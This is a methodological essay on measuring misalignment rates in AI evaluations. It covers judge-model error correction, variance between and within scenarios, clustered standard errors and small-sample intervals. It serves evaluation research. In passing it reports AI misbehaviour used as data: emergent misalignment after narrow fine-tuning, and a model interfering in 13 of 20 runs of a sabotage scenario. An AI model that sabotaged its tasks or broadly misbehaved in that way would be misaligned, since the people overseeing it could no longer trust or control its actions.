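A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and on 36.7% in a harder test. Running this judge ten times would give almost the same bias each time. Newer and larger judges did much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 changing its verdict on 2–4% of items.

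Two judges can also apply different standards. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Haiku labelled 940 responses as full compliance that the Llama judge labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened only 6 times. The compliance rate was therefore 8.3% from Haiku's labels and 5.6% from the Llama judge's, a gap that more responses would not narrow.

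For a misalignment rate, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of misaligned responses that the judge correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.) Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how they determine the score, which for misalignment becomes:

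observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 responses are misaligned, a true rate of 1%. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% flags 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 3%, it also flags about 30 of the 990 acceptable responses. The observed rate is therefore 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms. With the same judge, a model that gave no misaligned responses would still have an observed rate of 3%.

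The same judge distorts the relative change between two scores more than the change in percentage points. If training reduces the true rate from 5% to 1%, the observed rate falls from about 7.4% to 3.9%. The observed drop of 3.5 points is close to the true drop of 4 points, but misalignment seems to have fallen by about half when it fell by four fifths.

When the true failure rate is high, a judge's missed failures distort the score more than its false alarms. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against human labels for 320 responses. The judge caught 85.1% of the responses that people labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest. At these error rates, it overstates true rates below about 7% and understates higher ones. In one group of responses, people found 31.3% misaligned and the judge flagged 27.5%, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

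The greatest risk in a test of alignment training is that the training may change the judge's errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked judge models which version was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time, while one judge, Command R, leaned the other way. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers had a smaller effect, changing how often that model won by at most about 15 percentage points. These judges are older, and the effect sizes may not apply to current ones. But alignment training often makes a model more apologetic, which could lower its measured misalignment rate even if its advice is as harmful as before.

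Suppose the true rate is 5% both before and after training and the sensitivity stays at 90%. If the new style reduces the judge's false-positive rate from 3% to 1%, the observed rate falls from about 7.4% to 5.5%. Every repeat of the test would show this apparent improvement, even though training had not changed the true rate.

### Judges of emergent misalignment

Studies of emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad data causes broad misbehaviour, show that results can depend heavily on the judge. The judge usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

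*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* took a released model trained on risky financial advice and generated 400 new responses. Its author then had three judges score the same responses:

| Judge | Flagged as misaligned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 39 of 396 (9.85%) |
| GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI | 23 of 400 (5.75%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |

The original study reported about 21.5% for this type of model, with an earlier version of GPT-4o as the judge. The author could no longer access that version, so couldn't tell whether the gap between 21.5% and 9.85% came from the new judge, the new responses or both. The scores within the table are all for the same responses, so the differences between them are easier to attribute to the judging.

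The table doesn't show which judge is right. In a hand check of 100 responses, GPT-4o's flags were mostly correct, but it missed some cases that the author considered misaligned, and Llama 3.1 8B missed far more. The author was the only labeller, and the sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the check can't give an error rate for all 400.

A judge told to rate how well an answer fits human values can raise false alarms by marking down answers that are merely strange or broken. For example, a model trained on code may answer an ordinary question with a program. Dubiński and colleagues had a separate judge detect such answers, then excluded them before applying the cut-offs. In another experiment, they excluded recipes in the same way. But if one model gives many more irrelevant answers than another, excluding them means the researchers are comparing rates on different subsets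 of questions.

A judge can also be accurate for one kind of misbehaviour and less so for another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared two judges with human labels using a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hostility to humans, Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.00 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.72. For hallucination, Llama scored 0.71 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.89. The samples were small and the intervals wide. The two judges could still give a model almost identical overall scores, so comparing only those scores would not have revealed these differences. Researchers testing several values therefore need human labels for each one.

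### Correcting the score with human labels

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can turn the formula around:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the earlier example, this gives (3.87% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) = 1%. To estimate the error rates, people label a set of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the researchers compare those labels with the verdicts. The human labels must also be reliable. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, people labelled the responses without knowing which experimental condition each came from, and their agreement with each other was 0.92 on the same scale from chance to perfect.

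The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With θ for the true rate, *p* for the observed rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, it is:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of responses that only the judge scored, *m*₀ the number that people labelled acceptable and *m*₁ the number that people labelled misaligned. The formula treats responses as independent. If only the judge scores 10,000 responses and people label another 200 acceptable and 50 misaligned, the corrected rate in the example is 1%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of this error comes from estimating the false-positive rate, because 200 acceptable responses are too few to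 distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 2% or 4%.

At such low rates, it can be better to do without the judge. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen responses and counted the misaligned ones, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues worked out which approach is more precise for the same number of human labels. If a judge is right 95% of the time on both aligned and misaligned responses, the corrected score is more precise only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Well-aligned models will often have rates below that range.

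A third option is to use the judge as a filter. In the example with 1,000 responses, people could read all 39 that the judge flagged and find the 9 real failures. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 961 to estimate how many the judge missed. This focuses human time on the responses with most of the failures, but it can't rule out a rare type of failure that the judge never flags.

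Using one set of human labels to correct the scores of several models can mislead. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses as a measure of the judge's quality. When this difference is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. On biology questions, the difference for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, so a shared correction would be badly wrong for at least one of them. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction favoured the worse model, with an interval that excluded the true value. Correcting scores before and after alignment training therefore requires human labels for responses from both the original and the trained model.

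Fiedler found that a different correction works better with a weak judge. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of the test responses, and the researchers work out how much higher the judge's rate is than the human rate in that sample. They then subtract this difference from the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags 3.9% of all responses, while in the sample it flags 3.8% and people flag 1.0%, the corrected rate is 3.9 − 2.8 = 1.1%. The sample has to be random because, as Lee and colleagues show, the method becomes biased if the share of misaligned responses in the labelled set differs from the share in the test, as it would if the researchers had picked out suspicious responses to label.

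### Finding the source of a change

To find out why a score changed, testers can repeat one part of the test and keep the others fixed. They can only do this if they saved the full text of every response.

| Possible source | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Generate responses with new sampling seeds | Model, software, hardware and judge |
| Numerical differences | Generate responses at temperature zero, singly and in batches | Model, prompts and software |
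| Software or hosted model | Send saved prompts through another engine, or again at a later date | Prompts, settings and, if possible, weights |
| Random judge error | Score saved responses again | Responses, judge and its instructions |
| Systematic judge error | Have people or another judge score saved responses | Responses |

For numerical differences, testers can compare the text directly, so the judge doesn't add noise. For random sampling, they need the judge, and the variation between full repeats includes its random errors. The two parts add up as variances:

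variance between full repeats ≈ variance from new responses + variance from scoring again

If full repeats have a standard deviation of 2.0 points and re-scoring the same responses gives 1.2, variation in the responses accounts for √(2.0² − 1.2²) = 1.6 points. Even a perfectly consistent judge would then reduce the standard deviation only from 2.0 to 1.6 points.

Tests with tools or a simulated user have more sources of variation. In SimpleAudit, replacing the model that plays the user with a stronger one lowered the scores of safe models, and the strongest one lowered them so much that the differences between models almost disappeared. Testers can reuse recorded messages and tool results at the start of a conversation, but the recordings no longer fit once the tested model responds differently.

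In the worked case, if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable responses at random, we would expect about six scattered failures among the trained model's other 190 responses. There are none, so random errors at that rate are unlikely. But the judge could still be misreading something specific to the two scenarios that failed every time, such as an email that quotes a threat the model didn't make, and it would repeat that mistake in all five runs. The developer can find out by having someone read the ten responses from those scenarios.

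## Why a small set of scenarios gives an unstable score

Running the same scenarios many times averages out the randomness in a model's responses, but the score still depends on which scenarios are on the list. In the worked case, all ten failures after training came from 2 of the 40 scenarios. Suppose the model always fails 5% of the scenarios the developer might have written and never fails the rest. A list of 40 would then contain none of the failing scenarios 13% of the time and four or more 14% of the time. The same model could easily score 0% or 10% depending on the list, and rerunning the original list would not reveal this.

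### The variance of a score

Each scenario has a true misalignment rate, *p*, which is the share of responses that would be misaligned over an unlimited number of runs. The between-scenario variance, *B*, is the variance of *p* across the population of scenarios.

A single run of a scenario ends in a misaligned response with probability *p*, and the variance of this yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 0 for a scenario that always ends the same way and is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. The within-scenario variance, *W*, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all scenarios.

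The variance of a score from *N* scenarios with *R* runs each follows in three steps:

1. Averaging *R* independent runs of a scenario divides the noise from the runs by *R*, which leaves *W*/*R*.
2. The scenario is itself one draw from the population, which adds *B*. The variance of one scenario's average is therefore *B* + *W*/*R*.
3. The score is the average of *N* independently drawn scenarios, which divides the variance by *N*.

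variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller derives the same split for evaluations in general. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second, so the variance can't fall below *B*/*N* even with unlimited runs.

For yes-or-no results, *B* and *W* add up to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average misalignment rate. The same *m* can come with different values of *B* and *W*. Suppose *m* is 5%. If every scenario fails 5% of the time, *B* is 0 and *W* is 0.0475, so running a scenario again improves the estimate as much as adding a new one. If 5% of scenarios always fail and the others never do, *B* is 0.0475 and *W* is 0, so repeat runs don't improve the estimate.

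We can estimate the two variances from the worked case's results before training. For each scenario, we multiply the observed *p*(1 − *p*) by *R*/(*R* − 1), because *p*(1 − *p*) tends to underestimate the variance when there are only a few runs. Only the two scenarios with 2 failures in 5 runs contribute, with 5/4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3 each, so the average over 40 scenarios is *W* = 0.015. The variance of the 40 scenario averages is 0.096. This includes *W*/5 = 0.003 of noise from the runs, and subtracting it gives *B* = 0.093.

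With these values, the formula gives the standard error of other designs:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 5.2 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.3 points |

The developer's four extra passes reduced the standard error by only 0.3 points. Collecting one response to each of 200 scenarios would have required the same number of responses and more than halved the standard error.

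### The mistake of pooling all the runs

The five runs of each scenario agreed completely, so the last four added no information about how the model would behave in new scenarios. The 200 responses therefore count as only 40 independent pieces of data. Treating them as 200 gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 points, for the 5% rate after training, which is too low.

A clustered standard error treats all the runs of a scenario as one group. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the calculation is simple. We average the runs of each scenario, take the standard deviation of the averages, and divide by the square root of the number of scenarios. After training, two averages are 1 and 38 are 0, with a standard deviation of 0.221. The standard error is 0.221/√40, or 3.5 points, more than twice the pooled figure. (With only two failing scenarios, even this is a rough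 estimate, and a reliable interval needs special methods.)

The size of the mistake depends on the correlation of runs within a scenario:

ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

The correlation ρ is 0 if all scenarios have the same rate and 1 if all runs of a given scenario end the same way. Pooling the runs makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (*R* − 1)ρ), where *R* is the number of runs per scenario. In the worked case, ρ is about 0.86 before training and 1 after it, so the factors are 2.1 and 2.2. The factor grows with the number of runs; at a correlation of 0.75, it is 2 with five runs and nearly 5 with thirty.

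If the developer only wants the rate on these 40 scenarios, pooling overstates the standard error instead of understating it. Before training, pooling gives 2.3 points, while the correct value is √(*W*/(*N* × *R*)), or 0.9 points. After training, the formula gives 0 because no scenario had mixed results, but five runs with the same result don't prove that a scenario always ends that way.

Scenarios can also be related to each other, which can make the ordinary standard error too small. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which account for such relationships, for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, they were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, they were nearly twice as large. Alignment tests have the same problem when researchers generate several scenarios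 from one template.

Suppose the 40 scenarios in the worked case came from 8 templates with 5 scenarios each, and both failing scenarios came from the same template. That template has a failure rate of 40%, and the other seven have 0%. Clustering by template gives a standard error of 5.0 points, which is as large as the score.

When clusters differ in size, we subtract the overall score from each result, add up these differences within each cluster, and square each cluster's total:

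clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) / number of results

### What repeated runs gained on a coding test

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance for code. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. An automatic judge accepted or rejected each program. Their summary figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings.

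The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. As a result, pooled intervals were about half the proper width for a claim about new problems and about twice the proper width for a claim about these 99. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 59.6% of the problems, with a pooled interval 8.6 points wide. The proper width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for these 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60–72% of the time.

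Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited runs would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + *W*/*B* compared with a single run, which is the most that repeats could achieve. The median factor was 1.34, which would make an interval 14% narrower. For the model whose results varied most between runs, it would be 23% narrower. Repeats would help so little because, for 79.7% of problems on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

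With proper intervals, the researchers could not distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. They still recommend a pilot with two or three runs, because a single run can't separate variation between runs from variation between problems.

### Whether alignment tests behave the same way

These figures come from one coding test at a temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs could reduce the variance further on a test with more problems of middling difficulty. Miller works through such a case, in which the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12, *W* is 1/6 and the correlation is only 1/3. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds, which makes the interval 42% narrower.

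Refusal tests seem closer to the coding test. When Larsen gave harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests received the same label in all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Agreement across all 20 is harder to reach than agreement in five runs at one temperature, so most of these requests probably have true rates near 0 or 1.

Difficult dilemmas may be closer to Miller's example. In the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs, which puts *p*(1 − *p*) at 0.23, close to its maximum. A test of scenarios like this would benefit much more from repeats. The length and openness of the response could matter too. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variance in open-ended creative tasks to differences between runs. The corresponding share for code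 was about 26%, but this comparison is rough because the two totals include different things.

I therefore expect a high correlation in tests of clear-cut requests and a lower one in tests that researchers have tuned until the model responds inconsistently. A pilot can measure the correlation for a particular test.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model that always gives its most likely answer passes every scenario it previously passed more than half the time and fails the rest. This removes the within-scenario variance, which repeated runs could have reduced anyway. But it triples the between-scenario variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same scenarios can't reduce that.

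### When repeats are worth more

Repeats can help more when comparing two models on the same scenarios. The variance formula still applies, but *B* is now the variance across scenarios of the true difference between the models. If both models do worse on the same scenarios, this difference varies little and *B* is small.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that noise from the runs was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the runs did. For two models trained from the same starting model and tested on software tasks, the questions contributed about a sixth as much. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, averaging over many runs reduced the smallest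 detectable difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

This conflicts less with the coding study than it seems to, because Zhou and colleagues' limit on repeats applies to single scores. It also gives some reason to repeat scenarios when testing a model before and after alignment training, since the two versions are closely related. But alignment training is meant to change behaviour, and it may do so in only a few scenarios. In the worked case, two scenarios went from always failing to never failing, while 36 did not change. For the difference between the two tests, *B* is therefore about 0.051 and *W* only 0.015, so new scenarios would still help more than repeats.

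Repeats are also essential for questions about a single scenario, such as whether a patch removed a known failure. If the model fails that scenario 40% of the time, one run will miss the problem 60% of the time, five runs 8% and ten runs less than 1%. Rarer failures need many more runs. If the true failure rate is 10%, the model will still pass all five runs 59% of the time, so some of the scenarios with no failures in the worked case could have failure rates that high.

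### Twenty-six questions about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals*, by Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh, shows how much this matters for a published result. The researchers tested whether documents or demonstrations teach a value better. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as memos and research abstracts, in which concern for animals leads to good outcomes. They trained another copy on about as many questions and answers with a similar message.

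They tested both with ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), a set of 26 questions they had written. One asks for strategies to relocate a colony of urban foxes. A judge model passes or fails each response on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options. The score is the average, so higher is better. The researchers ran all 26 questions 30 times, giving 780 responses per model.

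The document-trained model scored 76.8% and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After both trained on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, a difference that the paper reports as significant (*p* = 0.001). After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The gap closed because the first model's score fell and the second's rose by 11 points, although the instruction examples had nothing to do with animals. The researchers suspect that the format of the second model's original training data had lowered its initial score.

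A footnote gives a standard error of roughly 0.3 points with 30 passes, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. If the figure describes sampling error at all, it must describe how much the score varies between passes over the same questions, not how much it would vary with new questions. With 26 questions, an error that small for new questions would require the questions' true scores to have a standard deviation of only 0.3 × √26, or 1.5 points. But in results for a later version of the test, published on Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* page, Claude Haiku 4.5's averages on the 13 criteria ranged from about 20% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

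The significance tests seem to use larger standard errors, but probably not the correct ones. The paper also compares documents written by three language models and reports *t*-values (differences divided by their standard errors) of 3.76 and 3.32. A standard test gives these values if it treats all 780 responses per model as independent pass-or-fail results, which suggests that the researchers pooled the runs in that comparison.

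We can estimate a more realistic error by assuming that the questions' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, like the criteria in the later results. Even with unlimited passes, the standard error of one model's score would then be 25/√26 = 4.9 points, about 16 times the reported figure.

The standard error of the gap between two models depends on how much the gap varies from question to question and on the number of questions. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across 26 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 20/√26 = 3.9 points. The table shows this calculation for the main comparison and for a separate experiment with a control.

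| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents or questions and answers, no further training | 76.8% and 40.4% | 36.4 points | 9.3 |
| The same, after 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% and 41.7% | 6.2 points | 1.6 |
| The same, after 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% and 51.7% | 0.5 points | 0.1 |
| Documents on animals or on urban density, after 5,000 ordinary examples | 55.7% and 44.8% | 10.9 points | 2.8 |

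The first gap is far too large to be an accident of which questions the researchers wrote, but the gap of 6.2 points could be one. It would exceed 1.96 standard errors only if its standard deviation across questions were below about 16 points, which is possible but can't be checked from the paper. The evidence that documents taught the value better at first is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their advantage survived the first round of ordinary training.

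The last row is the best evidence that the content of the documents mattered. The researchers generated the control documents in the same way but on urban density, which they chose because it has similar political associations. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the animal documents still led the control documents but no longer led the questions and answers. They also raised scores on separate questions about compassion for people, whom the documents never mentioned. But the model trained on them did worse than the control at giving actionable recommendations.

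The two experiments also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the animal-document models scored 52.2% in one experiment and 55.7% in the other. That difference is more than ten times the reported standard error, though chance may not explain all of it because the models' training was similar but not identical.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh list several other caveats. The document-trained model saw 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other model saw 0.19 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the format of the data. All the results come from one small model. The researchers hadn't checked the judge against human experts, and they ran many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also developed the questions alongside the training experiments, so the test was not fully held out.

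ANIMA has since grown to 115 questions. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of a single score would fall from 4.9 to 2.3 points, and that of a gap from 3.9 to 1.9. A gap of 6.2 points would then be more than three standard errors. Inspect Evals recommends at least five passes and reduced its default from ten to five in February 2026. Five passes over 115 questions produce 575 responses, fewer than the original 780, but they give a much more precise estimate of how a model would score on new questions. The gain will be smaller if some questions are close variants of each other, such as the same question asked about several species, which the test allows. Researchers should cluster such variants.

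### Wording as another source of variation

A scenario can describe the same situation in many ways, and a model may respond differently to each. We can add this to the variance formula. If researchers write *V* wordings of each scenario and run each wording *R* times, then:

variance of the score = (*B* + *C*/*V* + *W*/(*V* × *R*)) / *N*

Here *C* is the variance between wordings of the same scenario, and *B* is the variance between scenarios after averaging over their wordings. With one wording per scenario, the clustered standard error already includes *C*, because the effect of wording looks like any other difference between scenarios. Adding scenarios averages out the effect of wording. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) used this approach for a deception test in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, where a language model randomly rephrased each of 1,000 logic questions.

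Text that all the scenarios share is a bigger problem, because adding scenarios doesn't average out its effect. Suppose that every scenario in the worked case uses the same system prompt, and that switching between equally reasonable system prompts would change the overall misalignment rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combined with the 3.5 points from the choice of scenarios, this gives a standard error of √(3.5² + 3²) = 4.6 points. Using 4,000 scenarios would reduce the scenarios' contribution to about 0.3 points, but the total would still be about 3. Spreading the scenarios over four system prompts would halve the prompt's contribution to 1.5 points.

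*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a general formula with separate terms for items, prompts, judges and their combinations. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals became narrower while the error from the shared prompt and judge stayed the same.

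The scores also share one set of instructions to the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested different instructions with the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 harmful behaviours. Superficial rewording alone changed a model's measured rate of harmful responses by up to 20.1 points, and the largest change across all the instructions tested was 24.2 points. Typical changes will be smaller.

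Messing measured how much different sources contributed to the variance of the average score in a safety test with 141 items, each a prompt with a fixed response. Differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences between the items for 20.8%. The wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed between judges, which accounted for another 12.4%. Repeated scoring contributed less than 0.5%. Since the responses were fixed, this figure doesn't include the variation from running the tested models again.

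Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also found that the scoring method affected results more than the prompts did. The rate of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 15.5 points when only the scoring method changed, against 9.9 when only the set of prompts changed.

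Prompt wording matters much less on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, and that most of the variance came from the questions.

Close agreement between repeated runs can't show which kind of test a researcher has. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, for language models that rate learners' writing, that agreement between runs with one prompt and one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. To find out which kind they have, researchers can rewrite a few scenarios in several ways and run every version, including the original, equally often. If the averages of the different wordings vary no more than repeated averages of the original, wording is probably a minor source of error. The new versions must leave the ethical choice unchanged.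 For example, they can replace "shut down" with "switch off", but telling the model that it has a backup would create a different scenario.

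## Intervals and significance tests for small samples

In the worked case, the misalignment rate after training is 5%, with a clustered standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.8% to 11.8%. A misalignment rate can't be negative, so this interval poorly describes what the developer knows.

### Why the usual interval fails

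The figure 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which by the central limit theorem roughly describes how the average of many independent results varies around the true value. With few scenarios and a true failure rate near 0, the possible scores are lopsided, because they can't go below zero but can go well above the true rate. The standard error is also calculated from the same few results as the score, so a list that happens to contain few failures gives a score that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. A list with no failures gives an interval of zero width.

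If every scenario either always fails or never does, then with a true failure rate of 5% and 40 scenarios, the usual interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when none of the 40 scenarios fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem more generally by drawing 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100% and simulating 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured the coverage of each type of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. The usual intervals had too little coverage, especially on the smaller tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. These are averages over all true rates, and the shortfall can be much worse near 0, where developers hope a well-aligned model will score.

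Bowyer and colleagues accept Miller's formula for tests with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a safe minimum size because it depends on the test. Better intervals take one line of code, so there is little reason to use Miller's formula on an alignment test with tens or hundreds of scenarios.

The bootstrap is a popular replacement, but it is no improvement. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the observed results contain no failures, neither does any new sample, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap's coverage was also poor. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly every setting. This affects existing tools such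 as *evalci*, which reports a bootstrap interval alongside its paired tests.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For each candidate rate, it calculates the standard error from that rate instead of from the score, and it keeps the candidate if the score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. With *p* for the observed rate, *N* for the number of scenarios and *z* = 1.96, the two ends are:

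[*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

After training, the model failed the same 2 of 40 scenarios in every run and passed the other 38 every time, so we can treat each scenario as one yes-or-no result. The Wilson formula gives a midpoint of 8.9% and a half-width of 7.6 points, so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%. Its upper end is almost 5 points higher than that of the usual interval, and for a safety claim this correction matters more than the one at the lower end. In the coverage calculation above, which used a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 95% of the time.

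A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the test, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution:

Beta(1 + number of failed scenarios, 1 + number of passed scenarios)

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution, which any statistics package can calculate. Here the posterior is Beta(3, 39) and the interval is about 1.5% to 16.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. Unlike Wilson's, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

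The prior is open to criticism because few developers would consider a misalignment rate of 90% as likely as one of 1%. The main simulations also favoured this method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small tests, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals.

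The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, here 0.6% to 16.9%, guarantees coverage of at least 95% but is usually wider than necessary. Arawjo also settled on the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, so it seems a sensible default.

These intervals don't directly fit the results before training, when two scenarios failed in 2 of 5 runs. The developer could count a scenario as failed if any run failed, which gives 6 of 40 (15%), or if most runs failed, which gives 4 of 40 (10%), but neither matches the misalignment rate of 12%. To keep the averages across runs, the developer could use the interval Arawjo recommends, which is calculated on the log-odds scale and then converted back so that it stays between 0 and 100%.

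### Testing the fall from 12% to 5%

A significance test starts from the assumption that training had no effect. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under that assumption, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. The developer could analyse the same fall of 7 points in several ways:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors (*z*) | *p*-value |
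|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 200 responses in each test | 2.8 points | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Average each scenario's runs, but treat the two tests as unrelated | 6.0 points | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Average each scenario's runs and compare scenario by scenario | 3.7 points | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Exact sign test on the four scenarios that changed | – | – | 0.125 |

Pooling makes the fall look clearly significant, but only because it counts five runs of one scenario as five independent scenarios.

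The second analysis corrects this but discards useful information. Both tests used the same scenarios, and a scenario that was hard for the model before training tends to be hard for it afterwards. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one score from the other for each scenario and calculating the standard error of these differences. This gives the same result as the formula:

paired standard error = √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2 × *r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂)

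*SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and *r* is the correlation between them across scenarios. With standard errors of 4.9 and 3.5 points and a correlation of 0.66, the fall has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval of −0.2 to 14.2 points.

Pairing requires no extra data if the developer has kept the results for each scenario. How much it reduces the standard error depends on the models. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models on 100 questions before and after fine-tuning, and the paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

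The paired analysis still relies on the normal curve, although 36 of the 40 differences are zero. The sign test, which does not use the normal curve, ignores the scenarios that did not change and gives the probability that the others would all change in the same direction if improvement and deterioration were equally likely. For four scenarios, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Taking the size of each change into account gives the same probability because, of the 16 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the four changes, only the two with all signs the same give a total this far from zero.

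With this test, no result based on fewer than six changed scenarios can be significant, because even five changes in the same direction give *p* = 0.0625. Related scenarios reduce the number of independent changes, so if the four improved scenarios all came from one template, the developer would have only one.

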